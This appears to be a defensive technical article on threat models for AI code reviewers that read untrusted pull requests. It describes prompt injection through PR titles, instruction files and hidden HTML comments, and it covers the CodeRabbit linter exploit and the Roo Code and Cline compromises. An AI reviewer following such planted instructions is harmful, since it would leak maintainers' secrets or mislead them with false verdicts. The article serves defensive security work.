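# Trust boundaries for AI code reviewers and other tools that read repositories they do not control

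## How automated reviewers read a repository, and what a trust boundary is

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Software tools have long helped with this, such as static analysers, which use fixed rules to flag code patterns known to be faulty. An AI reviewer instead gives the code and the text around it to a large language model (a program that learns from very large amounts of text and produces text in reply), then reports findings or a recommendation. Other tools use related models to scan the packages a project depends on or to index source code for search.

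Much of what these tools read comes from people their users have never met. Take a public software library with three maintainers, many outside contributors, and 40 direct dependencies, which are packages by other people that its code calls. The maintainers use two AI reviewers: a review app run by a vendor, and a review job in the library's own build system. Anyone with an account on the site that hosts the code can submit text that at least one of these reviewers will read. A threat model for such a tool describes who could misuse it, through which input, and with what result. The first step in writing one is to trace how text reaches the tool.

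### Repositories, forks and runners

Public projects of this kind often live on GitHub, a site that stores code and the discussion about it. A repository is the project's folder and the history of every file in it. Each recorded change is called a commit and includes a short message from its author. A branch is a parallel version of the files inside the same repository. Everyone can read a public repository, but only people with write access can change it. According to GitHub's glossary, these are the owner and the collaborators the owner has invited. The owner is the person or organisation with administrative control, here the three maintainers.

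An outside contributor, who has no write access, works in a fork, which is an independent copy of the repository under the contributor's own account. According to GitHub's *About forks*, users can generally fork any public repository. The contributor edits the fork and then opens a pull request, a proposed change with a title, a description and commits, which the maintainers review before merging. The base branch is the accepted version that would receive the change, and the head branch contains the change. The site shows the line-by-line difference between the two (the diff) alongside a discussion thread. The library's accepted code doesn't change until a maintainer merges the pull request, but the text of the pull request is already on the library's pages, and the library's automated jobs can already read it.

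Those jobs routinely build, test and release software, a practice known as CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). On GitHub, a workflow file in the repository lists one or more jobs and the events that start them, such as the opening of a pull request. Each job runs on a machine called a runner, which is either a fresh virtual machine that GitHub supplies for every run or a machine that the owner provides. A job that acts on the repository, for example by posting a comment, needs an access token, which is a string of characters used in place of a password. GitHub creates a token at the start of each job. It works only for that repository and expires when the job ends, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. The owner can also give a job stored secrets, such as the key it uses to make paid calls to a model provider.

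### One review from start to finish

Suppose an outside contributor finds a bug in how the library parses dates and proposes a fix. The maintainers' review job starts automatically on such proposals, which they had to configure deliberately. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the company's ready-made component for running its Claude model in a workflow stops by default unless the user who triggered it has write access, and GitHub withholds stored secrets from runs triggered by a pull request from a fork. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI reviewers on live GitHub workflows, examines this fully automated arrangement, in which no maintainer approves the run first. The review then goes as follows.

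1. The contributor forks the library, changes two files and opens a pull request. The title, the description, the commit messages and the changed code are all the contributor's text, and other users can add comments underneath. The contributor may not be a person. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, name Devin, OpenAI Codex, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code among the AI agents that now open pull requests on behalf of users.

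2. Opening the pull request is an event, and the event starts the job. The runner receives a record of the event, including the contributor's title and description. Depending on the configuration, the same machine may hold the job's token, cloud credentials, package publishing tokens and keys for outside services, a list that comes from Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026).

3. The job checks out the code, which means copying it onto the runner. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, this step fetches the merge commit: the base branch with the contributor's changes in place. The maintainers' files and the contributor's files now lie in the same folders. The version-control system keeps a record of who last changed each line, but a file on disk carries no such label, and a program that opens it gets only the contents.

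4. The harness assembles the prompt. The harness is the software around the model that chooses what the model reads, runs its tool calls and holds its permissions. It puts together standing instructions from the vendor, the task the maintainers have set, and then the title, description, comments and diff. It passes these on as raw text, so the model also receives passages that a browser would hide from a human reader. Many harnesses load an instruction file as well, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, in which an owner writes down the project's conventions. Whose copy of that file the model gets depends on the tool. Since July 2026 GitHub's Copilot reviewer has taken it from the head branch, so that developers can try out new instructions before merging them, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review customization and configurability improvements* (2026).

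5. The model calls tools. It produces a request, for instance to open a file or run a search; the harness carries the request out and adds the result to the text the model is working from; the model continues, and often asks for something else. Each result can bring in a new author. To check the date fix, the model might open the source of one of the 40 dependencies, whose authors have no connection with either the contributor or the maintainers. It might also read an old issue thread, the output of a failing test or a web page. Nobody decided before the run started which of these it would read.

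6. A comment appears on the pull request. The harness posts it with the authority of the job's token or of an installed app, and the maintainers see a verdict, the reviewer's judgement on the change. The comment is also new text on the page. If the contributor pushes a correction and the job runs again, a harness that collects the discussion will feed the first review into the second, along with whatever the first review repeated from the contributor's description.

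In the last step, an AI reviewer's output becomes a later reviewer's input. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends treating one agent's output as untrusted when another agent receives it. The library's maintainers have reason to follow this advice because two reviewers read the same pull requests.

### Four kinds of tool

The job just described runs on the owner's runner. The owner picks the trigger, model, prompt and tools, and supplies the machine time and credentials. This kind of adoption is the easiest to count, because each installation leaves a workflow file. In September 2026, Isbarov and colleagues searched the code on GitHub and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 to OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 to Google's Gemini CLI Action. The number of active reviewers is probably lower,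 because one repository can hold several such files, a file can sit unused, and the actions also sort bug reports and write code. But the search also misses every reviewer that works without a workflow file.

A hosted review app runs on the vendor's machines, and the owner only grants it access to the repository. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a service in which several agents (models working in a loop with tools) examine the change and the surrounding code in parallel. A further step checks their findings against the behaviour of the code, and the app posts those that pass as comments on the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The app does not approve or block a change, and it reviews a pull request from a fork only when someone with write access asks for it in a comment. If the library's app works the same way, the date fix gets one review automatically,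 from the job, and a second only if a maintainer asks for it.

These two kinds can overlap. Copilot's reviewer is GitHub's own product, but its more autonomous features execute on runners. GitHub's *Code review* notes that an organisation that has switched off GitHub's runners gets a more limited review unless it provides its own. Someone writing a threat model therefore has to find out where a given tool executes, because the product category isn't enough to determine this.

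An agent or scanner on a developer's machine reads whatever the developer points it at. A local review command from Anthropic examines the developer's own unfinished work by default, but it also accepts a pull request number, in which case it reads a stranger's text on the developer's computer. OWASP warns that many developers let such agents act with the developer's full permissions and without confirming each step, so an attacker who controls the agent can do about as much damage as one who has taken over the workstation. Dependency scanners are also local tools of this kind when a maintainer runs them from a laptop before a release.

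An encoder is a model that turns code into a vector (a list of numbers that is similar for similar pieces of code) or into a label such as "vulnerable". A company might use one to index the library, so that a programmer who searches for "parse a date" finds the right function. A code comment can change the vector or the label, and therefore what the programmer finds, but it can't influence a reply or trigger a tool call because an encoder doesn't write text.

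### Operators, owners and the boundary between them

The operator of a tool is whoever runs it and bears the loss if someone misuses it. For the library's review job, the operators are the three maintainers, who also own the repository. They wrote or accepted every line on the base branch, so they have good reason to let an instruction file on that branch guide the reviewer, but not a file that an unknown account has just submitted in a pull request.

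Whether a repository counts as trusted depends on who is running the tool. Suppose a bank uses the library in its payment service, and the bank's security team runs an AI scanner over each new release. The scanner reads the same files the maintainers trust, but the operator is now the bank, which did not choose the maintainers, cannot discipline them, and would not notice if one of them sold his account. The library's instruction file is legitimate guidance in the maintainers' own job, but it is outside text in the bank's scanner. The bank may still decide to rely on the maintainers' reputation, but it has to make that decision itself. The maintainers are in the same position whenever their own tools read one of the 40 dependencies.

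A trust boundary is a point where data passes from an untrusted party to a component that acts with someone else's authority. If the contributor runs a personal AI assistant with their own credentials on code they alone wrote, the code crosses no trust boundary, because any harm falls on the contributor. The same code does cross one when it goes to the library's review job, which holds the maintainers' token.

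For that job, Isbarov and colleagues put the critical boundary between the operator's instructions (the standing prompt, the workflow configuration and the prompts built into the vendor's component) and external content (titles, descriptions, issue text and the code under review). For coding agents in general, OWASP draws further boundaries between the developer and the agent, between the agent and the outside servers that supply its tools, and between the agent and the model provider, which receives the code and its context. This last boundary concerns the data that leaves, so it hardly matters for a library whose code is already public. It is important for the bank, though, if its scanner also sends the private code that calls the library.

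### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, adds that this diverts the model from the task its more trusted user intended. The slides separate direct injection, in which the attacker controls the prompt, from indirect injection, in which the attacker controls a file, issue, web page or tool output that the model reads later. Code reviewers mostly face the indirect form. The contributor never logs in to the runner, because the job fetches the contributor's text and passes it to the model. Injection can also be unintentional, and the slides list accidents and stale files among its sources. For example, an old note in a dependency telling automated tools to skip a folder could distort a review in the same way as a planted one.

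The weakness comes from how a language model takes input. The model receives one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and uses the whole sequence to compute what should come next. That sequence contains both the maintainers' request to review the change and the contributor's description of it.

SQL injection is a related problem in older software. Text that a visitor types into a web form reaches a database as part of a command, and the database executes it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. That remedy does not carry over easily to an AI reviewer, because the description is supposed to influence the review. If the contributor explains that the fix deliberately changes how the library rounds seconds, a good reviewer takes that into account. A sentence that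 informs the reviewer can look much like one that instructs it, and telling them apart requires a judgement about meaning, which the harness leaves to the model.

To help the model make that judgement, harnesses mark which parts of the sequence come from the operator, and developers train models to give those parts more weight. But the marks are tokens too, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that can fail on some inputs. Isbarov and colleagues describe the newest models as increasingly resistant to instructions in a pull request's description, although several models that ignored an instruction there followed it when it came in an instruction file. In the second case, the harness had presented the contributor's file to the model as the operator's guidance.

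## What changes from the threat model of conventional static analysis

Static analysers were reading strangers' code long before language models could, and some have a setting called a threat model. That setting concerns attackers who send input to the finished program, such as a visitor who types a malformed date into a website that uses the analysed library. A threat model for the analyser itself concerns a different attacker, someone who wrote part of the code it reads. The two are easy to confuse because both are called threat models.

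### Two different attackers

GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, follows data from its source, where it enters a program, through assignments and function calls. It raises an alert if data from an unsafe source, which programmers call tainted, can reach an operation where a hostile value would do harm, such as a database command. The *CodeQL documentation* defines a threat model as a named class of sources that the user can switch on or off. The "remote" class, on by default, covers network requests and responses. The optional "local" class covers files, command-line arguments, environment variables, database reads and a few other inputs, and users can enable some of these without the rest.

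GitHub first offered the choice for Java (*Code scanning is now more adaptable to your codebase*, 2023). The standard setup now offers it for Java, Kotlin and C#, and GitHub recommends the default for programs where only network requests can carry tainted data (*Editing your configuration of default setup*).

Suppose the date library reads a table of time zones from a file on the user's machine. By default, CodeQL does not treat that file as an unsafe source. If an attacker could plausibly replace the file, the maintainers should add local files to the analysis, though this will probably produce more alerts. Neither choice addresses any threat to the analyser from the contributor who rewrote the function that reads the table. GitHub describes the setting as deciding which tainted data counts as a risk to "your application", which does not include the analyser.

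An AI reviewer needs one threat model for the library it reviews and another for the review job itself. Maintainers can improve its reviews by stating in its task that dates arrive from strangers over the network. They also have to work out what a hostile pull request could do to the review job, which they can't learn from details about the library's users.

### Settings for careless authors

Static analysers raise false alarms, so they usually let developers silence warnings, most often with a suppression comment, a marker in a fixed format that tells the tool to ignore a line. Semgrep, an analyser that searches code for risky patterns, applies these markers by default, according to its command reference. It also skips any folders listed in an ignore file in the repository. Without a custom ignore file, it skips the usual folders for tests and copied-in packages.

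An outside contributor can therefore add a faulty line and the marker that silences the alert in the same pull request. The marker saves time when the contributor has checked the alert and found it mistaken, but the analyser also suppresses the alert when the contributor planted the fault. The maintainers can still see the marker if they read that line of the diff.

Research on suppressed warnings mostly describes developers who are hurried or mistaken. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examines 1,425 open-source Java projects that used the analysers FindBugs or SpotBugs, and lists misleading suggestions and incorrect assumptions among the reasons for suppression. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns about useless suppressions and the risk of silencing a warning unintentionally. Both studies cover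 ordinary development, so they don't show how often people use suppressions to hide something on purpose.

Vendors know that suppression markers can be abused. SonarSource's *Track uses of "NOSONAR" comments* describes a rule that tracks the company's own marker, which it describes as useful against false alarms but open to abuse. SonarSource's *Tracking in-line suppression comments* covers the same kind of check in a 2026 version of its server. Semgrep has a switch that makes a scan disregard the markers. On the company's paid platform, a suppressed finding still leaves a record with the status "ignored", and scans for leaked passwords and keys disregard the ignore file, according to Semgrep's guide to exclusions. In GitLab's *Add support to SAST for the --disable-nosem option*, an undated feature request, customers ask for the same switch in GitLab's built-in scanning, which lacked it at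 the time.

The bank that scans each release of the library would have good reason to use such a switch, because it has no grounds for accepting the maintainers' suppressions without checking them. Its security team would then have to review every false alarm that the maintainers have already dismissed.

Project files can also change an analysis less visibly. CodeQL automatically picks up "model packs" from a particular folder in the repository. These describe how data moves through outside packages that CodeQL doesn't recognise, and an entry can mark a function as having no data flow through it. If that entry is wrong, whether by accident or on purpose, it could hide a real data path from the analysis.

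The vendor EclecticIQ explicitly relied on the assumption that the code being analysed is trusted when it assessed a flaw in a component of ESLint, a JavaScript linter (a static analyser that checks for style problems and common mistakes). The flaw could let an attacker execute code on the machine during linting. EclecticIQ's *EIQ 2019 0033* classes the alert as a false positive for the company's product, because EclecticIQ lints only its own code and the flaw affects only those who run ESLint on untrusted code. That conclusion is reasonable for EclecticIQ, but it wouldn't apply to the library's maintainers, who lint pull requests from people they don't know.

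### Analysis that executes the project

The ESLint flaw was a bug, and a newer version of the component removed it. Other conventional tools execute a project's code to get their results. To find a project's dependencies, a scanner may have to call the package manager or build the project, and a build can execute almost anything. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that the company's scanner may automatically execute code on the user's computer for this reason. Semgrep can build projects if the user turns on an experimental option, and its documentation calls the resulting execution of project code a security risk.

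Microsoft ran into the same problem when it designed a restricted mode that let programmers open and read untrusted code safely in its Visual Studio editor. The mode left out code analysers because they require builds that the editor performs in the background (Microsoft, 2021).

BoostSecurity Labs, a research group, keeps an inventory of such behaviour called Living Off the Pipeline. It lists ordinary development tools that an attacker can exploit by controlling the files those tools read, without touching the workflow file. According to the group's *Exploiting CI/CD with Style(lint)*, the most common case is a linter or formatter that loads plug-ins named in the project's settings. The inventory also covers build tools, test runners, and programs designed to run commands stored in project files.

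Even without a language model, a formatting check may expose a publishing key to a contributor. This can happen if the library's maintainers run the check on every pull request, with the key available on the same runner, and the contributor controls the formatter's settings. Most maintainers would expect a test run to execute the contributor's code, because tests are code, but a formatting check looks much safer.

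### The CodeRabbit incident

In January 2025, a security researcher took control of a production server belonging to CodeRabbit, which sells a hosted review app. He only had to submit a pull request to a repository where he had installed the app. Amiet (2025) published the details for his employer, Kudelski Security, that August in *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, long after CodeRabbit had fixed the fault.

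CodeRabbit's app asked a language model for a review and could also run dozens of conventional analysers on a change, including RuboCop, a linter for Ruby. The app looked for a RuboCop settings file anywhere in the repository and passed it to the linter. Those settings can name extensions, which are Ruby files that RuboCop loads and executes, so the pull request could supply both the settings and the code. Amiet tested this on his own private repository with a free trial account, and his code ran on CodeRabbit's server.

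The linter's process had inherited the service's environment variables, the values a program receives when it starts, which often include credentials. Amiet's code could read them all, including keys for Anthropic and OpenAI, a GitLab token, the address and password of a database, and the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

Anyone who held the app's private key could authenticate to GitHub as CodeRabbit and create access tokens for the accounts that had installed the app. Each token expired within ten minutes, but the holder could keep making new ones. Customers had allowed the app to read and write their code, so an attacker could have copied private repositories, rewritten a project's history, or replaced the files on its download page with malware. The app had no permission to edit workflow files, which blocked one direct way to extend the attack.

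Amiet's headline gives the reach as one million repositories, a figure from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that it probably includes repositories on GitLab and other hosts, where the GitHub key would not work. The app's installation count on GitHub is a firmer number. It has more than 80,000 installations, each covering one or more repositories. Amiet tried the key on a couple of installations, listed CodeRabbit's own private repositories, and went no further.

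The language model reviewed the pull request correctly, and the app posted a comment warning of a critical security risk while the server was executing Amiet's code. The linter was a separate program that ran without waiting for the model's review, so a better model would not have prevented the incident.

CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company already ran its tools in sandboxes (closed environments that cut a program off from the rest of the system) but had mistakenly deployed RuboCop outside them. The company reports that it confirmed the problem and disabled RuboCop within one hour, replaced the relevant credentials within three, and moved RuboCop into a sandbox within twelve. According to Amiet's timeline, the company confirmed the fix to him six days after his report, which is compatible with an earlier repair.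 CodeRabbit also audited its other services, found none outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks to prevent deployment outside it. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, which is slightly weaker than the flat statement at the top of its post that nobody had.

Amiet recommends assuming that untrusted code will run and leaving it nothing worth stealing, by running these tools in an isolated environment with no inherited credentials and either no network access or a short list of permitted destinations. He advises against trying to block every way the tools might execute code, because there are dozens and any update can add another.

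CodeRabbit's later design follows much of this. *Our security posture* (Gill, Khanna and Loker, 2025) describes a new sandbox for every review. It contains a short-lived token for the repository under review and no other secrets, and it cannot reach the company's internal network. But the sandbox still holds a copy of the customer's code, tools can connect to the internet when they need to, and Gill and colleagues don't specify the token's permissions. Their conclusion that an intruder would find "nothing of value" there therefore seems too strong. Still, an intruder could now expect to reach one repository, whereas the same fault previously exposed all of CodeRabbit's customers.

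### A command injection with no model involved

Some flaws in AI products are entirely conventional. Roo Code is an AI agent that writes code inside a programmer's editor. NVD's *CVE-2025-58371 Detail*, a September 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that a GitHub workflow run by Roo Code's developers used information from pull requests in a privileged context without first making it safe. An attacker could execute commands on the runner, read the repository's secrets, change its code and publish malicious releases without special access or any action by a maintainer. GitHub rated the severity 9.9 out of 10, and the developers fixed the flaw in version 3.26.7.

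The database classifies this flaw as operating-system command injection. Text from the pull request became part of a command, which the machine ran. The attack did not require a model to read the text, so a team that tested only whether Roo Code's model resisted manipulation would have missed the flaw.

The library's review job could contain the same mistake. Its workflow handles the contributor's title and description before the model sees them, for instance to log the title or decide whether to review the change. A threat model that begins at the prompt omits those steps.

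### What the language model changes

CodeRabbit and Roo Code show that old and new tools have to be compared assumption by assumption, because they don't divide into safe and unsafe.

| Assumption | Static analyser | AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which bytes can change its behaviour? | Code that its rules examine, settings files, and comments in a fixed suppression format | Any text that reaches the model, including ordinary comments, names, descriptions and tool results |
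| Does escaping the input work? | Yes, where the input should only ever be data; no, where a settings file can load code | Not reliably; marking outside text makes an attack harder |
| Does a second run give the same result? | Generally yes, with the same version, settings and files | Not necessarily, even on an identical commit |
| What may the tool do? | What its program and plug-ins do | Whatever the harness's tools permit, in an order the model settles during the run |
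| Can an author argue with the result? | Only by changing the code, a setting or a suppression | Yes, in plain language |
| What does a run cost? | Mainly machine time | Machine time and model use; $15 to $25 on average for Anthropic's hosted service |

A static analyser's rules usually work on a parsed representation of the code, so ordinary comments don't affect them. An AI reviewer receives the comments as part of its input, and they may change its review. If someone writes in a comment that another function has already checked a value, the model may look for that function and confirm the claim, or it may just accept the claim as true.

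A suppression comment is the closest equivalent to prompt injection in conventional tools, because both let the author of a change influence the tool checking it. A suppression marker has a fixed form, though, so SonarSource can count its uses and Semgrep can offer a switch that disables it. Nobody can list every sentence that might sway a language model. An operator could strip all comments before the review, but variable names and text inside the program would remain, and the reviewer would lose explanations it needs to understand the change.

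An AI reviewer would be less useful if it were not open to argument. A static analyser that flags the date fix for its unusual rounding will keep flagging it until someone adds a suppression or changes the rule. An AI reviewer can read the contributor's reason and drop the complaint. But it can also drop a justified complaint after reading a false reason, and the operator cannot prevent that without also losing the useful behaviour.

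Two AI reviews of the same commit can differ, because the software that runs a language model usually picks among likely next tokens with some randomness, and the vendor may replace the model between runs. A contributor who can trigger new reviews by pushing small changes therefore gets several attempts at a favourable one. A single clean run after a fix is also weak evidence that the fix worked.

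Static analysers aren't perfectly repeatable or complete either. By default, Semgrep gives each rule five seconds per file, skips a file after too many rules time out on it, and ignores files larger than about one megabyte. A slower machine could therefore produce fewer findings. But these limits are documented, and the operator can raise them and rerun the scan.

The number of possible actions also changes. Static analysers can have considerable powers, as RuboCop's settings could lead to arbitrary code execution, but an operator can find the mechanisms behind those powers in the manual and switch them off or confine them. With an AI reviewer, the operator chooses the tools but not the order in which the model uses them. Permissions to read files and post comments may each look harmless, but together they allow a reviewer to copy something from the runner into a public discussion.

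A smaller risk is that an outside contributor can spend the maintainers' money by pushing many updates to a pull request, if each update starts a paid review. Anthropic's hosted service avoids this for forks by waiting for someone with write access to request a review. The library's automatic job has no such check. Contributors could already tie up a runner with a slow static analysis, but model fees raise the amount at stake.

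### How far the SQL injection comparison holds

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it may lead people to expect a fix for prompt injection that does not exist. Security engineers often make the comparison, which is attractive because SQL injection has a known fix.

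Both problems do start with a system that acts on untrusted text as if it were an instruction. The same thing happens in cross-site scripting, where a web page executes an attacker's text as part of its own code.

SQL injection and prompt injection differ in how they can be fixed. A database engine treats a command and a stored value as different kinds of thing, and the standard fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query, relies on that difference. A language model has no such division between the maintainers' request and the contributor's description. According to David C, training models to favour instructions, marking outside text as data, and detecting attacks are all attempts to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

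This argument rests on how the models work, and David C states it with some caution. Isbarov and colleagues found newer models increasingly resistant to instructions in a pull request's description. If resistance became high enough, the missing division might hardly matter in practice, but it would be hard to know when that point had come. A test of a model covers only the inputs that the testers tried, and an attacker can look for others. A parameterised query protects even against inputs that nobody has thought of, because the protection does not depend on what the input says.

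The two incidents above help relate prompt injection to older security problems. Roo Code's flaw was close to SQL injection. Nothing in a pull request's metadata needed to act as a command, so the developers could separate metadata from commands without losing any function. CodeRabbit's flaw was different because a settings file is meant to direct the linter. Escaping the file's contents would have made it useless. The company instead confined the linter so that a hostile file could do little damage.

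Prompt injection is more like the CodeRabbit case. The contributor's description is supposed to influence the review, so the main defence is to limit what a misled reviewer can do. But prompt injection is a little harder to defend against. BoostSecurity Labs advises operators to specify exactly which settings file each tool uses, so that the author of the pull request can't choose it. An operator can do the same for an AI reviewer's instruction file, but not for the code under review, which the model must read.

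David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually repair a conventional one, but he argues that a language model will stay confusable, so designers should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can use. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. He is particularly wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether, and of filters that block known phrases, which an attacker can always get around by rewording the text.

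He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In the date fix, the review job should be able to do only what the contributor could do, such as read the public code and write a comment, so it should not hold the key that publishes new releases.

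The rule works well for the reviewer's actions but less well for its verdict. The contributor can always post a comment calling the fix safe, but the maintainers will give it little weight. If the contributor gets the reviewer to post the same opinion, the maintainers may believe it, even though the reviewer has used no privilege beyond writing a comment. The contributor has gained the reviewer's credibility, which token permissions do not control.

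SQL injection is nearly 30 years old. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. Another decade of breaches led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare. He fears that developers will repeat the pattern with language models. Safer defaults could help here too, but they would mainly have to be narrow permissions, because language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query.

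### Precautions that carry over

Much of the older practice applies unchanged to AI reviewers. The isolation that Amiet recommends for linters also contains a reviewer that has followed a hostile instruction, because isolation works regardless of why a program misbehaves. Workflow scripts must still handle titles and branch names as data. BoostSecurity Labs also suggests copying an untrusted repository into a separate folder, since many tools load settings from the folder they start in. This reduces the number of files that conventional tools can load as settings by accident, and an AI review job often runs several such tools.

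Monitoring is still useful too, but there is more to record. David C advises keeping enough information to recognise an attack in progress, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers will probably need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

Before AI agents became common, code editors had also begun asking programmers whether they trust the people who wrote a folder's code. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code does this when a programmer opens an unfamiliar folder. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious or where it came from, but the programmer often knows. If the programmer says no, the editor opens the folder in a restricted mode that disables features that could run its code. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* gives language extensions as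 an example, since they may run code from the folder to do their work.

The same trust decision now applies to AI agents. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, agents will not run at all in a folder that the user has not trusted. Theia IDE, another editor, lists AI tool calls, along with debugging and extensions, as ways that code from an opened folder can run on the user's machine.

This check makes sense for a developer who has just downloaded an unknown project. It works less well for a pull request, because the answer applies to a whole folder. When the library's review job checks out the date fix, the folder contains years of work by the maintainers and two files changed by a stranger. Trusting the folder means trusting the stranger's files as much as the maintainers', while refusing would stop the review. The job also starts automatically, with nobody there to answer, so the maintainers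 have to decide in advance whose text it may act on.

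## Listing everyone who can supply input

The library's maintainers need to know whose text their review job receives before they can decide whose text it may act on. An input inventory is a table that records this, with one row for each kind of material the tool reads. Each row records who can write the material, whether a human reviewer sees it, when the tool fetches it, and whether it can change after its author has been checked.

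The best place to start is the job's configuration, because the job reads more than the pull request page shows. The workflow file shows which events start the job, which parts of the event record it copies into the prompt, and which tools the model may call. The maintainers can then run the job on a harmless pull request of their own, save the full text that reaches the model, and add a row to the table for anything in that text that doesn't have one. They should repeat this whenever the vendor updates the harness or they add a tool, because either change can introduce new authors.

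### Filling in the columns

The first column should name everyone who can write the material, even if they never have. sisaku-security's *AI Action Prompt Injection Rule*, which documents a check for workflow files, sorts the fields of GitHub's event records by who controls them. Outsiders control titles, descriptions, comments, review text, commit messages and the names of their own branches. GitHub sets the issue number, the repository's name, the run number and the commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the files. Branch names are easy to overlook because they look system-generated.

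An issue title alone can be enough for a serious attack. In February 2026, attackers compromised the repository of Cline, an AI coding agent. According to sisaku-security, the project's workflow copied the title of each new issue into a model's prompt, and a title written by an attacker led to the theft of a release token and then to a malicious version of the Cline package.

A person who sees the material might notice something odd and stop the run, or at least distrust the verdict. This only helps if they see the same text as the model, and often they don't.

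The later a job fetches an issue's text, the longer someone has to change it. A job that takes the text from the event record gets it as it stood when the event happened, while a job that takes only the issue number and asks GitHub for the text later also gets any edits made in between. sisaku-security recommends the later fetch because it keeps outsiders' text out of the prompt the operator wrote, which is a real benefit, but it also leaves time for someone to edit the issue. sisaku-security also recommends putting the text in an environment variable, which it describes as giving the model data instead of instructions. This claims too much, since the text still enters the model's input when the model reads the variable.

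Code changes after submission too. Sun, Randrianaina and colleagues (2026) examined 935,011 pull requests from 1,445 well-maintained GitHub projects and found that about a quarter included at least one force-push, which replaces a branch's commits with rewritten ones. Contributors usually do this to tidy up their work or respond to a review. The share of pull requests that changed in some way is probably higher, because some of the others will have received ordinary additional commits. A maintainer who looks at the date fix and then asks for an AI review may get a review of different code. The maintainers can prevent this by recording the hash of the commit they looked at and having the job fetch that commit.

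### The library's inventory

For the library's review job, the completed table looks like this.

| Input | Who can write it | Does a maintainer see it? | When does the job fetch it? | Can it change after the author check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | The contributor | Yes, in the diff | At checkout | Yes, with any push, unless the job fetches one fixed commit |
| Other files | The maintainers, and past contributors whose work they merged | When they merged it | At checkout; the model opens files as it needs them | Only through another merge |
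| Instruction files | The maintainers on the base branch; the contributor on the head branch | Yes, if the change touches one | Before the model starts | Same as the branch they come from |
| Title and description | The contributor, and anyone with write access | Yes, as the page displays them | With the event, or later from the site | Yes, if the job fetches them later |
| Commit messages and branch name | The contributor | Only if they look | With the event or at checkout | Commit messages can, through rewritten commits |
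| Issues and comments | Anyone with a GitHub account | In the threads they follow | During the run | Yes, by the author, a maintainer or a program with permission to edit |
| Hidden markup | Anyone who can write the text around it, and the project's own templates | No | With the text around it | Same as the text around it |
| Images | The contributor and commenters | Yes, but perhaps not the version the model gets | When a model opens them | Yes, with a push or an edit |
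| Dependencies | The authors of the 40 packages and of the packages those use | Rarely | During a build, or when the model opens the source | With each release, unless the maintainers fix the exact version |
| Web pages | The site's owner and anyone who can post there | No | During the run | At any time |
| Tool output | Whoever wrote the code or data the tool processed | Only in the job's log | During the run | It can differ on every run |
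| Files left by earlier runs | The earlier job and, through it, everyone whose text that job read | Rarely | Usually at the start | Yes, until someone deletes them |

Instruction files have their own row because models may follow a request there that they ignore in a description, as Isbarov and colleagues found.

The row for other files has a long list of writers, though it looks like the safest. Outside contributors have sent the library code and documentation for years, and the maintainers read those changes to see whether the code worked, not to find sentences that might influence a language model. *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of people who could plant text in a project's files: a malicious maintainer, a contributor whose pull request gets merged, and an attacker who has taken over a dependency.

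Files that the model seems unlikely to open still belong on the list, because it is hard to predict which ones it will open. Day and colleagues gave an AI agent 100 open-source repositories and asked it to explain each one. The agent opened the README, the project's introductory page, in 86% to 92% of sessions, depending on how modular the project was. In a subset of ten repositories, it opened a particular source file two folder levels down about as often, in 86% of sessions, and less often when the file lay deeper. The study used one open-weight model and a task that encourages browsing, so a reviewer that starts from a diff will probably open fewer files.

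### Text and pictures that people see differently

The hidden passages that reach the model with the raw text are mostly HTML comments, which GitHub never displays. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text hidden this way. After they removed the markers left by common bots, 3.4% of the items still contained hidden text. Most of it was harmless, such as notes to human editors or commented-out passages.

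Classification by language models and a manual review left 2,281 items with hidden text that addressed AI agents, or 16 per million. Only 43 of these were attacks, meaning attempts to make another party's agent act against that party. That is about one in 3.3 million items. The attackers chose their targets with some care. More than half of the attacks addressed a specific agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues, and 19 targeted repositories of six large technology companies. All but four of the 43 attacks were in issues, which any account can open.

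A library with three maintainers is therefore unlikely to receive such an attack in a given month. But the real rate of prompt injection is higher than these figures, because Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text and did not search commit messages, code or instruction files.

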